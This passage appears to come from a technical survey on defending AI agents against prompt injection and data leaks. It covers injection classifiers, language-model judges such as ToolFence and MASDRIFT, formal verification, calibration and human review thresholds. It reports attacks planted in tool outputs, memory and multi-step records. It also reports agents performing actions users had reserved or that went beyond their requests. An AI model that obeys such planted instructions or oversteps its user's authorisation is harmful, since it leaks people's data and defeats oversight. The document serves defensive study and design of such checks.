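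PIGuard's training data explains much of this. It includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks used in the test. It also includes 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the attacks in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's wording gave no advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs' developers trained their classifier on injections planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in five of the classifier's data sources.

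False-alarm rates transferred between the two agent benchmarks much better than detection rates did. An operator can also measure them without attack examples by running the classifier on the agent's past tool outputs. Formatting has a large effect on false-alarm rates. Changing Sheltron's setting for the source of a text from "other" to "tool result" cut its false-alarm rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, but PIGuard still detected only 3.0% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

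Liu's detection rates are probably too high, because the attacks were fixed in advance and Liu chose the thresholds on the same harmless texts used for the test. The records in both agent benchmarks are also tidier than a real web page like the venue's.

Subject matter can also cause false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data. They then tested it on 872 harmless prompts from public collections, on topics such as security and system prompts, and it flagged 31% of them. They chose difficult prompts, so 31% isn't an everyday false-positive rate, but an agent working for a security team would see such text all the time. Another of their classifiers flagged 25% of harmless legal texts and almost no medical ones, though the legal figure varied widely between training runs. The same classifier caught only 44% of attacks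 phrased in programming vocabulary.

The scores shifted with retraining. Shire and Kim trained one model five times from different random starting points, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An operator therefore has to tune the threshold again after every retraining.

### Harmful-content classifiers

Harmful-content classifiers look for things like threats or instructions for violence, and a planted sentence such as "also send the list to this address" contains neither. Shire and Kim tested Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B, which covers a broad range of harms, as an injection detector. It found fewer than half of the injections and flagged 18% of the difficult harmless prompts. It returns a category instead of a score, so an operator has no threshold to adjust. *PIDS-Bench* does not test Llama Guard on its main purpose, which is finding harmful requests.

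Using an injection classifier to detect harmful content also fails. On the mixed collection in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), ProtectAI's injection classifier found none of the harmful requests and 8% of the injections hidden in other content, with 4.2% false alarms. A classifier from Deepset found 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. An operator who wants rules about both injections and harmful content needs a separate field for each. The scores may also measure different things. AWS's harmful-content score, for instance, measures severity.

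### DLP products that infer the user's purpose

Security vendors now sell DLP for agents, which checks an action as well as the data in it. Help Net Security's *Obsidian expands AI agent security with runtime policy enforcement* describes one such product. According to Obsidian, its engine combines the company's own classification labels with identity and employment records. Its sample policy blocks "Highly Sensitive" files for agents acting for anyone outside the executive team. Enforcing this policy requires correct labels but no new judgment about the text when the agent acts.

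Bedrock Data, another vendor, claims to go further. In Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*, the company says its Agent DLP infers the business purpose behind a user's request and compares the agent's actions with that purpose and with the customer's policy. It also says the product reviews the whole session to catch permitted actions that together expose data. Customers write their policies in ordinary language. Bedrock Data's chief executive says that in early deployments the riskiest activity often matched no existing policy, which would explain the appeal of a more flexible check.

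The inferred purpose is a judged fact, and the announcement gives no figures for how often the inference is right or how often the product blocks legitimate work. It also doesn't explain how the product turns a policy in ordinary language into a decision. If a model interprets the policy each time, the customer relies on that model for the rule as well as the facts.

Knowing the purpose could help with the participants' email. A venue that serves lunch has a good reason to receive dietary needs, so a ban on all health data would block something useful. Bedrock Data says its product can also mask one part of a dangerous combination, such as a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis. If it masked the names, kitchen staff would know how many gluten-free meals to prepare without learning who had ordered them. But the venue may also need the names for badges, and the employee's request to "send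 the list to the venue" doesn't specify which use is intended.

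## Evidence from language-model judges

None of these detectors can determine whether "the venue" and events@harbour-hall.example are the same party, so that question requires a judge. But many questions an operator could ask a judge have answers that are of little use in a rule.

### A question about the recipient

Suppose the operator asks, "Is this email safe to send?" The judge might answer "no" because the sheet reveals an illness, because the address looks odd, or because a sentence on the venue's page resembles an injection. The rule gets the same "no" each time and can only stop the email. "Did the user name this recipient?" covers much less, but its answers are more useful:

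| Answer | "Is this email safe to send?" | "Did the user name this recipient?" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Send it | Go on to check what the file contains |
| No | Block it without knowing what was wrong | Block it and tell the agent to look for another recipient |
| Cannot tell | Have a person review the whole email | Ask the employee to confirm one address |

If "cannot tell" is not an allowed answer, a judge that lacks the necessary information has to guess, and the rule can't distinguish that guess from an informed answer.

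Some products combine the answers to several broad questions into one score. *LLM judge in Guardrails*, from the data-platform vendor Cloudera, describes a judge that rates each tool call on whether it is within the application's scope and whether its arguments are free of dangerous values. Each criterion has a default weight of 50, and the product blocks calls that score below a threshold, 70 to 75 by default. If the total is a weighted average, a call that gets 100 for scope and 50 for its arguments scores 75 and passes. A rule based only on the total can't treat dangerous arguments separately.

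It helps to remove everything that code can answer before writing the judge's question. Even if the employee wrote only "the venue", the host can search the employee's calendar for the proposed address. If it finds an entry that the employee wrote, such as "Training day, 12 November, Harbour Hall, events@harbour-hall.example", the judge only has to decide whether the request refers to this event and no longer has to work out who owns the address.

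```
# Illustration
Question: Does the request refer to the event in entry 7?
Inputs:   the user's request, the file name,
          the employee's calendar for November
Answers:  yes, no, cannot_tell
          (cannot_tell: more than one event would fit, or
          the request gives too little information)
Quote:    the words in the request that refer to the event
          or its venue, copied exactly
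Output:   {"quote": "...", "answer": "..."}
```

As in ActGov, the model can only choose from a fixed list. The prompt never asks whether to send the email, so the judge doesn't need to know the company's policy, and the operator can change that policy without testing the prompt again. A rule can then combine the judge's answer with the facts that code supplies:

```
# Illustration
recipient_supported if {
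  j := input.annotations.event_match
  j.answer == "yes"
  count(j.quote) >= 8
  contains(input.snapshot.request, j.quote)
  contains(input.snapshot.entry, input.policy_target.value.to)
}
```

The last two lines check that the quoted words are in the request and that the address is in the calendar entry. The quote must have a minimum length because every text contains the empty string, so a judge that quoted nothing would otherwise pass. Even if all five conditions hold, the email rule still has to account for the dietary column.

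### Narrow questions and small models

Splitting a policy into narrow questions can also make the answers more accurate, at least with small models. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into a program. A model answers each question with one of a fixed set of labels, while ordinary Python code selects the text for each question and combines the answers. One of the paper's policies requires a support agent to escalate a conversation when the customer has raised the same unresolved issue at least three times. For a policy like this, the model could judge whether two messages raise the same issue, and the code could do the counting. Each question has to include its own definitions and exceptions because the model that answers it is not given the policy.

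The table gives accuracy with the small model gpt-5.4-nano on four tasks: checking an automated critic of fitness messages, deciding on escalations, checking an agent's plan, and identifying which items on a screen a user means. The last column gives the overlap between the chosen and the correct items.

| Method | Critic | Escalation | Plan | Screen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad question | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
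| One broad question, reworded by an optimiser | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Checklist of yes/no questions | – | 0.58 | 0.54 | – |
| SCOPE | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The checklist also asks narrow questions, but it scores each case by the share of "yes" answers and did little better than a single broad question. How a program combines the answers therefore seems to matter as much as how it divides the policy into questions. A few lines of code can express an exception such as "unless the customer has added new information", which an average can't.

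Stronger models gain less from narrow questions. With extended reasoning, gpt-5.5 scored 0.94 on the critic task from one broad question, higher than gpt-5.4-nano with SCOPE. When Mazza and Levi ran their search with gemini-3.5-flash on that task, it selected a single question. They tested their own company's system on fairly small test sets (124 cases for the screen items). For an operator with a strong model, the main benefit of narrow questions is probably that rules can use the answers, rather than higher accuracy.

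### ToolFence's authorisation judge

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) let the judge decide more. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls. The list includes the required source of each sensitive argument, such as a recipient or an amount. A deterministic monitor compares every proposed call with the list. If a call needs a permission that the list lacks, a separate judge can grant it. This judge sees the required source of each argument but not its value, which the monitor checks afterwards.

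Li and colleagues also tested a simpler version in which a judge reviews every call. The published prompt for such a judge supplies the user's request, the proposed call and, where available, a label for the origin of each argument. Code computes these labels by comparing strings:

- `user` means that the value appears word for word in the request.
- `tool:<name>` means that the agent copied it from that tool's output.
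- `model` means that it appears in neither.

Each label can come with an excerpt of up to 400 characters from the source. The prompt tells the judge to treat `user` as strong support and `model` as a reason to deny. A `tool` label counts as support only if the user asked the agent to get that kind of value from that source.

The address in the participants' email would get a `tool` label, because the agent copied it from the venue's website. The employee asked the agent to send the list to "the venue" but never mentioned the website, so a judge that followed the prompt strictly would deny the call. If the employee had written "use the address on their website", the judge could allow it.

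When unsure, the judge must also deny any call that would change something. This is cautious, but "deny" then covers both attacks and unclear requests, so a rule can't send only the unclear ones to a person. An extended version of the prompt partly solves this by adding the answer `needs_evidence`, which holds the call back and lets the judge name a read-only tool to use first. For the email, that tool could be the calendar.

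The table shows results for an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, tested on 800 cases from Agent Security Bench with instructions planted in tool outputs or the agent's memory.

| Configuration | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Judge calls per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Judge on every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
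| ToolFence without argument checks | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
| ToolFence without the judge | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |

Running a judge on every call stopped most of the attacks. The full system let through about 15 fewer of the 800 attacks and took half as long to run. Removing the judge from the full system left attack success almost unchanged, but the agent then completed fewer tasks than with no defence at all. The argument checks provided most of the protection, and the judge let legitimate work through when the initial list was too short.

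Attacks that unfold over many steps were harder to stop. On AgentLAB, which spreads an attacker's instructions over several records, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against a defended agent running on Qwen3-max, compared with 76.3% without the defence. Li and colleagues explain that such an attack can make a malicious step look necessary to the task, so the judge may grant too broad a permission.

A correct origin label can also mislead. In a separate test, the monitor, at its strictest setting, wrongly accepted five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task in which the attacker had deceived the user, whose own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so the label `user` was accurate.

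### MasDrift's three answers

The defence in *MASDRIFT* (2026), by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, is closer to using a judge as a source of facts. Their benchmark has 600 office tasks in which the user asks for preparation but reserves the final step, for example by asking for a batch of vendor payments to be prepared but not sent. Even with no attacker, this restriction can get lost when a supervising agent passes the work to other agents. Without a defence, teams organised under supervisors carried out reserved actions in 11.7% of tasks.

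In the more successful of two defences, a model reads the original request and writes a rule for every tool. The rule states the tool's permitted scope and whether the agent may use it now, only after approval, or never. When an agent proposes a call, a second model checks whether the arguments fit the scope, unless code can do so. The second model outputs "match", "uncertain" or "mismatch", and is instructed not to consider approval.

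A fixed rule produces the verdict. Let $\rho$ be 0 for a match, 1 for uncertain and 2 for a mismatch, and let $\zeta$ be 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never". The verdict depends on the larger number,

$$\max(\rho, \zeta),$$

where 0 means allow, 1 means ask the user and 2 means deny. Whatever the scope model answers, it can't release a tool marked "never", or one marked "after approval" without asking the user. If the scope model fails to answer, the system treats the result as "uncertain".

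For the participants' email, the scope might be "the participants' list, to the venue", with permission to send now. The scope model receives only this rule, the tool's description and the call's arguments. None of these connects events@harbour-hall.example with the venue, so the model should return "uncertain", and the employee gets a question. ToolFence's judge would probably have denied the same call.

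The defence reduced reserved actions with all six model combinations that Xu and colleagues tested, and it blocked at most 3.5% of the calls that the tasks required. But the test automatically approved every confirmation request, so the 3.5% excludes calls that would have interrupted a person.

### Agreement with people

Xu and colleagues also used a judge to score the finished runs, and compared its scores with human labels. Fixed rules counted the unauthorised actions, because matching a call against the list of reserved tools takes no interpretation. The judge assessed these actions only as a cross-check and could not change the count. It decided two other criteria that do require interpretation. Over-disclosure means that sensitive content reached someone outside its permitted audience. Constraint loss means that the user's restriction weakened or disappeared when one agent briefed another.

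The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, assessed each criterion in a separate call at temperature zero, with three human-reviewed examples in the prompt. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Over-disclosure | Constraint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with human labels | 141 | 132 |
| Judge agreed with the label | 92.2% | 90.9% |
| True cases found | 39 of 39 | 50 of 60 |
| Other runs wrongly flagged | 11 of 102 | 2 of 72 |
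| Kappa, judge and labels | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Kappa, human raters | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Overall agreement was nearly the same for both criteria, but the judge made different kinds of errors on each. For over-disclosure, a "no" from this judge was always right and a "yes" was wrong about a fifth of the time. For constraint loss, a "yes" was nearly always right, but the judge missed a sixth of the true cases. An operator who knew only that the judge was "over 90% accurate" might assign people to review its "yes" answers when most of the errors were in its "no" answers, or the reverse.

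The judge came close to human agreement on constraint loss but not on over-disclosure. Kappa for the human raters also roughly indicates how clear each question is. The raters disagreed mainly about runs where a restriction had disappeared from a briefing but nobody then broke it.

These figures may overstate the judge's performance. A model drafted the labels and a person then confirmed or changed them, which could have biased some labels towards a model's reading. Xu and colleagues also deliberately included many true cases, so in ordinary use a larger share of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The judge read whole runs after they had finished, whereas a judge that checks calls to a sending tool before they run has to decide with less information.

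### Repeated runs and changes of wording

A judge that agrees with people on one run may answer differently on the next. Mazza and Levi ran four models five times each on the screen-items task and counted the cases in which the prediction changed at least once. Two open-weight models that ran SCOPE programs changed their predictions in 5–7% of cases. The other two models, which were given the whole task as one question, changed theirs more often: gpt-5.5 in 37% of cases and gemini-3.1-pro in 26%.

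This large difference can't all be credited to narrow questions, because the first two models ran with reasoning switched off, while the other two reasoned at length, which itself makes answers less stable. A fair comparison would give the same model both forms of the question with the same settings. Still, the 37% figure is a reason for caution about using a reasoning model's one-off verdict as a recorded fact.

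A judge's accuracy also depends on the wording of its instructions. In the SCOPE table above, the first two rows use the same model and task, and the optimiser changed only the instructions. Accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.55 on the screen items but fell slightly on the critic task. An edit that looks like a clarification can therefore change the evidence as much as a new model would, so the evidence record should include the prompt's version.

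Mazza and Levi also cite research on verdicts that shift with the position or surface form of the text. An operator can test for this by rerunning stored cases with the permitted answers in reverse order or the question rephrased, and counting how many verdicts change. As with a model update, the operator should compare that count with how many verdicts change when the cases are rerun with the same prompt.

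A judge might also favour proposals written by its own model, or share that model's blind spots. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge all their agents, including one that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. Xu and colleagues used a DeepSeek judge to score runs by a smaller DeepSeek model. Neither group designed its experiment to measure favouritism. In the agent teams without a supervisor, the DeepSeek judge reported far more over-disclosure by the DeepSeek agents than by any others. Favouritism would have led it to report less, but those agents may simply have disclosed more. An operator could test for favouritism by having agents on different models propose the same calls and comparing the judge's errors across those models.

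### Reasons and quotations

Judges often give a reason with their decision. ToolFence's judge can give a reason of up to 25 words, which the output format places after the decision. A reason written after the decision can't have influenced it. It might still correctly describe what led to the decision, or it might equally be a plausible justification for a decision that had another cause.

When the judge writes its reason before its answer, the reason can affect the answer, but the order doesn't show that it did. An operator can test this by changing the fact that the reason cites. If the judge's reason for "yes" is that the calendar names Harbour Hall, the operator can delete that entry and run the judge again. If the answer is still "yes", the calendar entry was not decisive. The test requires a second call, so it suits an audit of sampled cases better than a check before every email.

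A quotation is easier to check because a program can look for it in the source. When ToolFence first compiles the user's request into permissions, the model has to quote the words that authorise each action that changes something, and the controller finds those words in the request. For instance, "Book a flight" authorises booking a flight but not reserving a hotel.

The string match proves only that the quoted words appear in the text. Suppose the employee wrote, "Don't send it to the venue until Monday." The quotation "send it to the venue" matches exactly, yet the request forbids sending the list today. Quoting the whole sentence would let a human reader catch this mistake, but the program would still miss it. The program must also check that the quotation comes from the right text, since a sentence on the venue's website can't show what the employee asked for.

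Quotations are therefore most useful for rejecting answers with invented support and for speeding up human review. A reviewer who sees the question, the answer and one quoted sentence from the request can usually tell within seconds whether the sentence supports the answer. A free-form reason takes longer to check because the reviewer has to go back to the sources.

### Text translated into logic

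A longer explanation can also read well but be wrong. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the example of a park's admission policy. Entry costs $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the final expense. Visitors can pay part of the fee with credits that cost $0.60 per dollar of value, but anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A senior asks a chatbot whether $35.40 is enough to get in, and the chatbot says it is not.

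Without credits, the senior would pay $35.75, so the chatbot seems right. But with the smaller discount and $15 worth of credits, the cost is

$$(0.75 \times 37.50 + 10 - 15 + 9) \times 1.1 = 35.34,$$

which is just within the budget. Two Claude models, working in reasoning mode, accepted the chatbot's answer and gave plausible but flawed explanations. A solver found the combination with credits.

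The solver is part of AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares statements with a written policy. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which experts can inspect and correct. Several models then independently translate each new statement into premises $P$ and a conclusion $C$. In the example, the premises are that the visitor is a senior, it is the low season and $35.40 is available. The conclusion is that the visitor can't enter.

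The service then compares the translations by meaning, so different formulas for the same claim count as agreement. The confidence of a claim is the share of translations from which "if $P$, then $C$" follows, not counting translations that make $P$ impossible. If two of three translations support the claim, its confidence is 2/3. By default, all three must support it. Otherwise, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous and shows two conflicting versions.

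If the translations agree, the solver checks the claim against the policy. "Valid" means the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises, and "invalid" means it contradicts them. "Satisfiable" means the conclusion could be true or false, as in the park example. The service has separate results for premises that contradict the policy, text it can't translate into the policy's terms, and text that is too long. A rule can respond to each result differently, for example by asking the user for the missing fact after "satisfiable".

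AWS reports a soundness of 99.4%, which it defines as

$$1 - \frac{\text{wrongly approved answers}}{\text{all decisions}}.$$

By this measure, a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The counts from AWS's own test, on a benchmark called ConditionalQA-logic, are more informative:

| Method | Soundness | Wrongly approved | Correctly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 99.4% | 10 of 558 | 169 of 1,131 |
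| One translation | 98.4% | 27 of 558 | 317 of 1,131 |
| Three judges, all must agree | 98.2% | 30 of 558 | 366 of 1,131 |
| One judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 97.9% | 35 of 558 | 400 of 1,131 |
| The same judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 49 of 558 | 622 of 1,131 |

With three translations, the service approved fewer than 2% of the answers it should have rejected, but only 15% of those it should have accepted. That could work if approved answers go out at once and a person or another check handles the rest. As the only check on an agent, it would stop most legitimate work. Extended thinking made the single judge approve more of the answers it should have accepted, and also more of those it should have rejected.

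The same figures show that a stated confidence of 1.0 does not guarantee a correct answer. The service reported that confidence when all three translations agreed, yet 10 of the 179 answers it approved were wrong. When three ordinary judges agreed, 30 of 396 approvals were wrong. Agreement between models is at least something an operator can count. A single judge can also state a probability, as MasDrift's judge does with its confidence score, but the judge generates that number as text, and its accuracy is unknown until someone compares it with labelled cases.

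Agreement between models can't reveal a misreading they all share. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) uses a different check. It translates a statement into logic, back into ordinary language and into logic again. A solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent, and if they differ, the system looks for the step that went wrong. This detects meaning lost in translation, but a misreading of the original statement may carry through all three steps.

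Testing only the final result can miss translation errors too. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a logic-based guardrail for agents, cites research on wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. For example, if a translation turns "contractors and staff may receive the list" into a rule that covers only staff, every test with a staff member would pass, and the error would stay hidden until a contractor was wrongly refused.

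*FOL-Proof* (2026) instead compares a translation with the possible readings of the original sentence, and separates "not equivalent" from cases where the analysis is incomplete or the solver reaches no conclusion. For the participants' email, such a check could confirm that the formula means "send the list to the venue". The address would still have to come from the calendar or the employee, because the sentence doesn't contain it.

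## Error rates, calibration and thresholds

Detectors and judges make two kinds of error: they miss some harmful calls and flag some harmless ones. Let $H$ stand for "this call would leak data" and $A$ for "the detector raises an alarm". The detection rate $d$ and the false-positive rate $f$ are then

$$d = P(A \mid H), \qquad f = P(A \mid \text{not } H).$$

A person who receives an alarm needs a different number, the probability that the finding is true, $P(H \mid A)$. This number, called precision, also depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of all calls that are leaks. By Bayes' theorem,

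$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

### Rare leaks and frequent alarms

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls, of which 100 are leaks. The detector catches 95% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless calls.

| | Leaks | Harmless calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 8.7%, are real. The detector is rarely wrong about a harmless call, but there are 999 harmless calls for every leak. Catching every leak would raise the share of real alarms only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 49%.

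In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected a security officer who received 100 false alarms a day and two real ones to stop responding.

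A benchmark can hide this problem. If half the test cases are leaks, 99% of the same detector's alarms are correct.

An operator can raise the base rate by checking recorded facts before running the detector. Suppose all 100 leaks are among the 10,000 emails to outside addresses. A rule can then skip the detector for the other 90,000 calls, which leaves 95 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about half of the alarms are real. This assumes that the detector is no worse on outside emails than on other calls, and that the rule correctly identifies outside addresses, including mailing lists.

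### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the emails that score 0.9 are leaks. To check this, an operator has people label a set of emails, groups the emails into score bands and counts the leaks in each band. The table shows invented results for the 10,000 outside emails.

| Score | Emails | Average score | Leaks | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
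| 0 to 0.2 | 9,000 | 0.05 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 600 | 0.35 | 12 | 2% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 250 | 0.65 | 25 | 10% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 150 | 0.92 | 54 | 36% |

This detector ranks emails well, since the share of leaks rises with the score, but its scores are far too high. Someone who took them for probabilities would expect about 138 leaks in the last row, which has 54. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, noted a similar pattern in naive Bayes, a common type of classifier that tends to rank cases correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

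The simplest way to recalibrate is to replace each score with the observed share of leaks in its score band, so that the rule receives 0.36 instead of 0.92. With enough labelled cases, the operator can fit a smooth rising curve instead, and should check it on a second labelled set. Recalibration doesn't reorder the emails, so it can't make the detector better at telling leaks from harmless emails.

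Researchers often summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between the stated and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of cases in each band. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applies it to models that screen prompts and responses. For the table above, the error is about 0.086. Half of that comes from the first row, which has a gap of only five percentage points but contains most of the emails. The last row contributes less than 0.01, although its scores are off by 56 points. A rule that blocks emails with high scores depends on that last row, so the average can look acceptable when the scores the rule uses are badly wrong.

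*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) therefore also counts the wrong answers that guard models gave with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was one of the strongest classifiers in the comparison, but it had substantially higher calibration error and made more of these confident mistakes than LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces.

### Thresholds from costs

Once the probabilities are calibrated, the costs of the two errors determine the threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that an email is a leak, $C_D$ the cost of a wrong denial and $C_M$ the cost of a missed leak, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Denying the email then costs $(1-p)C_D$ on average, and allowing it costs $pC_M$. Denial is cheaper when

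$$p > \frac{C_D}{C_D + C_M}.$$

If a missed leak is 200 times as bad as a wrong denial, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the rule should deny even an email that is 99% likely to be harmless. Elkan similarly notes that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally bad. Software often uses 0.5 by default, and scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this is most likely not the best choice.

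The threshold can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. A rule for email could similarly lower its threshold as the number of people listed in the attachment rises. The attachment's row count is a recorded fact, so only the probability would come from a model.

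Few companies know what a leak costs them, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Lowering the ratio from 200 to 100 raises the threshold from 0.5% to 1%. An operator can try several plausible ratios and see how many verdicts change.

### The review band

Asking a person is a third option, with its own cost. Suppose a wrong denial costs 1, a missed leak 200 and a review 0.2, and that the reviewer is always right. The average costs are:

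| Verdict | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | $200p$ |
| Deny | $1 - p$ |
| Escalate | $0.2$ |

Review has a lower expected loss than allowing the email when $p$ is above 0.1%, and a lower expected loss than denying it when $p$ is below 80%. A person should therefore review the email when $p$ is between 0.1% and 80%.

The idea dates from work by Chow in 1970, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) restates. In the standard version, either error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of $c$, so the classifier abstains when the probability is between $c$ and $1-c$. With $c = 0.2$, it abstains between 20% and 80%. The lower threshold drops to 0.1% here because a missed leak has 200 times the loss. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the decision depends only on which side of each threshold the probability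 is on, so calibration matters most near the thresholds.

For the 10,000 outside emails in the calibration table, the last three rows all belong in the review band. A person would read those 1,000 emails, and the rule would never deny one on the detector's evidence alone. The first row, at 0.1%, is on the band's lower edge because reviewing its 9,000 emails would cost 1,800, the same as letting its nine leaks through. Nine leaks in 9,000 emails are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.19%, so even this many labels are too few to determine which choice is cheaper.

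### Reviewers who err or tire

Real reviewers miss things. If a reviewer lets through a share $m$ of the leaks (and never stops a harmless email), a review costs $0.2 + 200mp$ on average, and the band narrows quickly:

| Leaks the reviewer misses | Review is cheapest between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% and 80% |
| 5% | 0.11% and 7.3% |
| 20% | 0.13% and 2.0% |
| 40% | 0.17% and 0.99% |

The upper threshold moves most, because sending a probable leak to a tired reviewer is worse than denying it outright. If the reviewer misses 40% of leaks, the rule should deny all 1,000 emails in the last three rows of the calibration table, even though 909 of them are harmless.

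A miss rate of 40% is plausible. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 such actions, or 40%. Another group could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance. They saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average instead of 18) but blocked even less, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what came up. Fewer prompts alone evidently don't make people careful. These were volunteers in a simulation, and trained staff with real data at stake may do better.

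Several sources suggest that reviewers also get worse with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% came to approve more. The paper's analysis of reviewers' comments points to habituation, although the agents' code may have improved. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

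Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect up to a fixed number of reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. A model scored 125 actions by a coding agent, and Turan varied the share that went to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The simulation also leaves out the monotony of reviewing almost entirely harmless actions, since two thirds of the actions in the set needed to be stopped or approved.

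That monotony can itself make people miss more. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the best-known experiment on visual search, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies consistently explain this in the same way, which is that people see rare targets about as well as common ones but demand more evidence before reporting them. Reading emails is a different task from searching X-rays or luggage, but the same thing could easily happen. If it does, it breaks the tie over the 9,000 low-scoring emails in favor of leaving them out, because adding them would make the queue ten times as long and cut the share of leaks in it from 9% to 1%.

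*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. For emails, the operator would plant fake leaks that the system cannot send. This measures $m$ directly and may also help reviewers. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which short blocks with many targets, and feedback after each, made searchers more willing to report rare targets afterwards.

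### Several judged facts in one rule

If a rule uses five judged facts, each right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right with probability

$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86.$$

The errors may not be independent, especially if one model supplies all five facts. The chance that all five are correct is 97% if they are always wrong together, and 85% if no two are ever wrong together.

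Not every error changes the verdict. Suppose the rule allows an email only if the models judge all five facts favourable. A harmless email with five favourable facts gets through only if the models make no error, so the rule wrongly denies 14% of such emails. A harmful email with one unfavourable fact gets through only if the models are wrong about that fact and right about the other four, which happens in $0.03 \times 0.97^4$, or about 2.7%, of cases. If the rule instead required just one favourable fact, a harmful email with five unfavourable facts would get through 14% of the time. Joining judged facts with "and" therefore lets fewer harmful emails through but wrongly denies more harmless ones, while "or" does the reverse.

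Errors also add up over a task. If an agent makes 20 harmless calls per task and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of its tasks will have at least one.

### Estimating error rates from labelled calls

Measuring how often a detector is wrong requires labeling a sample of calls by hand. A random sample works badly for rare events. In the first example, 1,000 random calls would include only about one leak, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

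It is better to sample alarms and silent calls separately. If an operator labels 200 of the 1,094 alarms and finds 17 leaks, the precision is probably between 5% and 13%. Missed leaks are harder to estimate. Suppose the operator labels 2,000 of the 98,906 silent calls and finds no leak. When $n$ cases contain no event, the upper 95% limit on its rate is roughly $3/n$, here 0.15%. That still allows for 148 missed leaks and a detection rate as low as 39%, so the sample gives the operator very little information about the rate they care about most.

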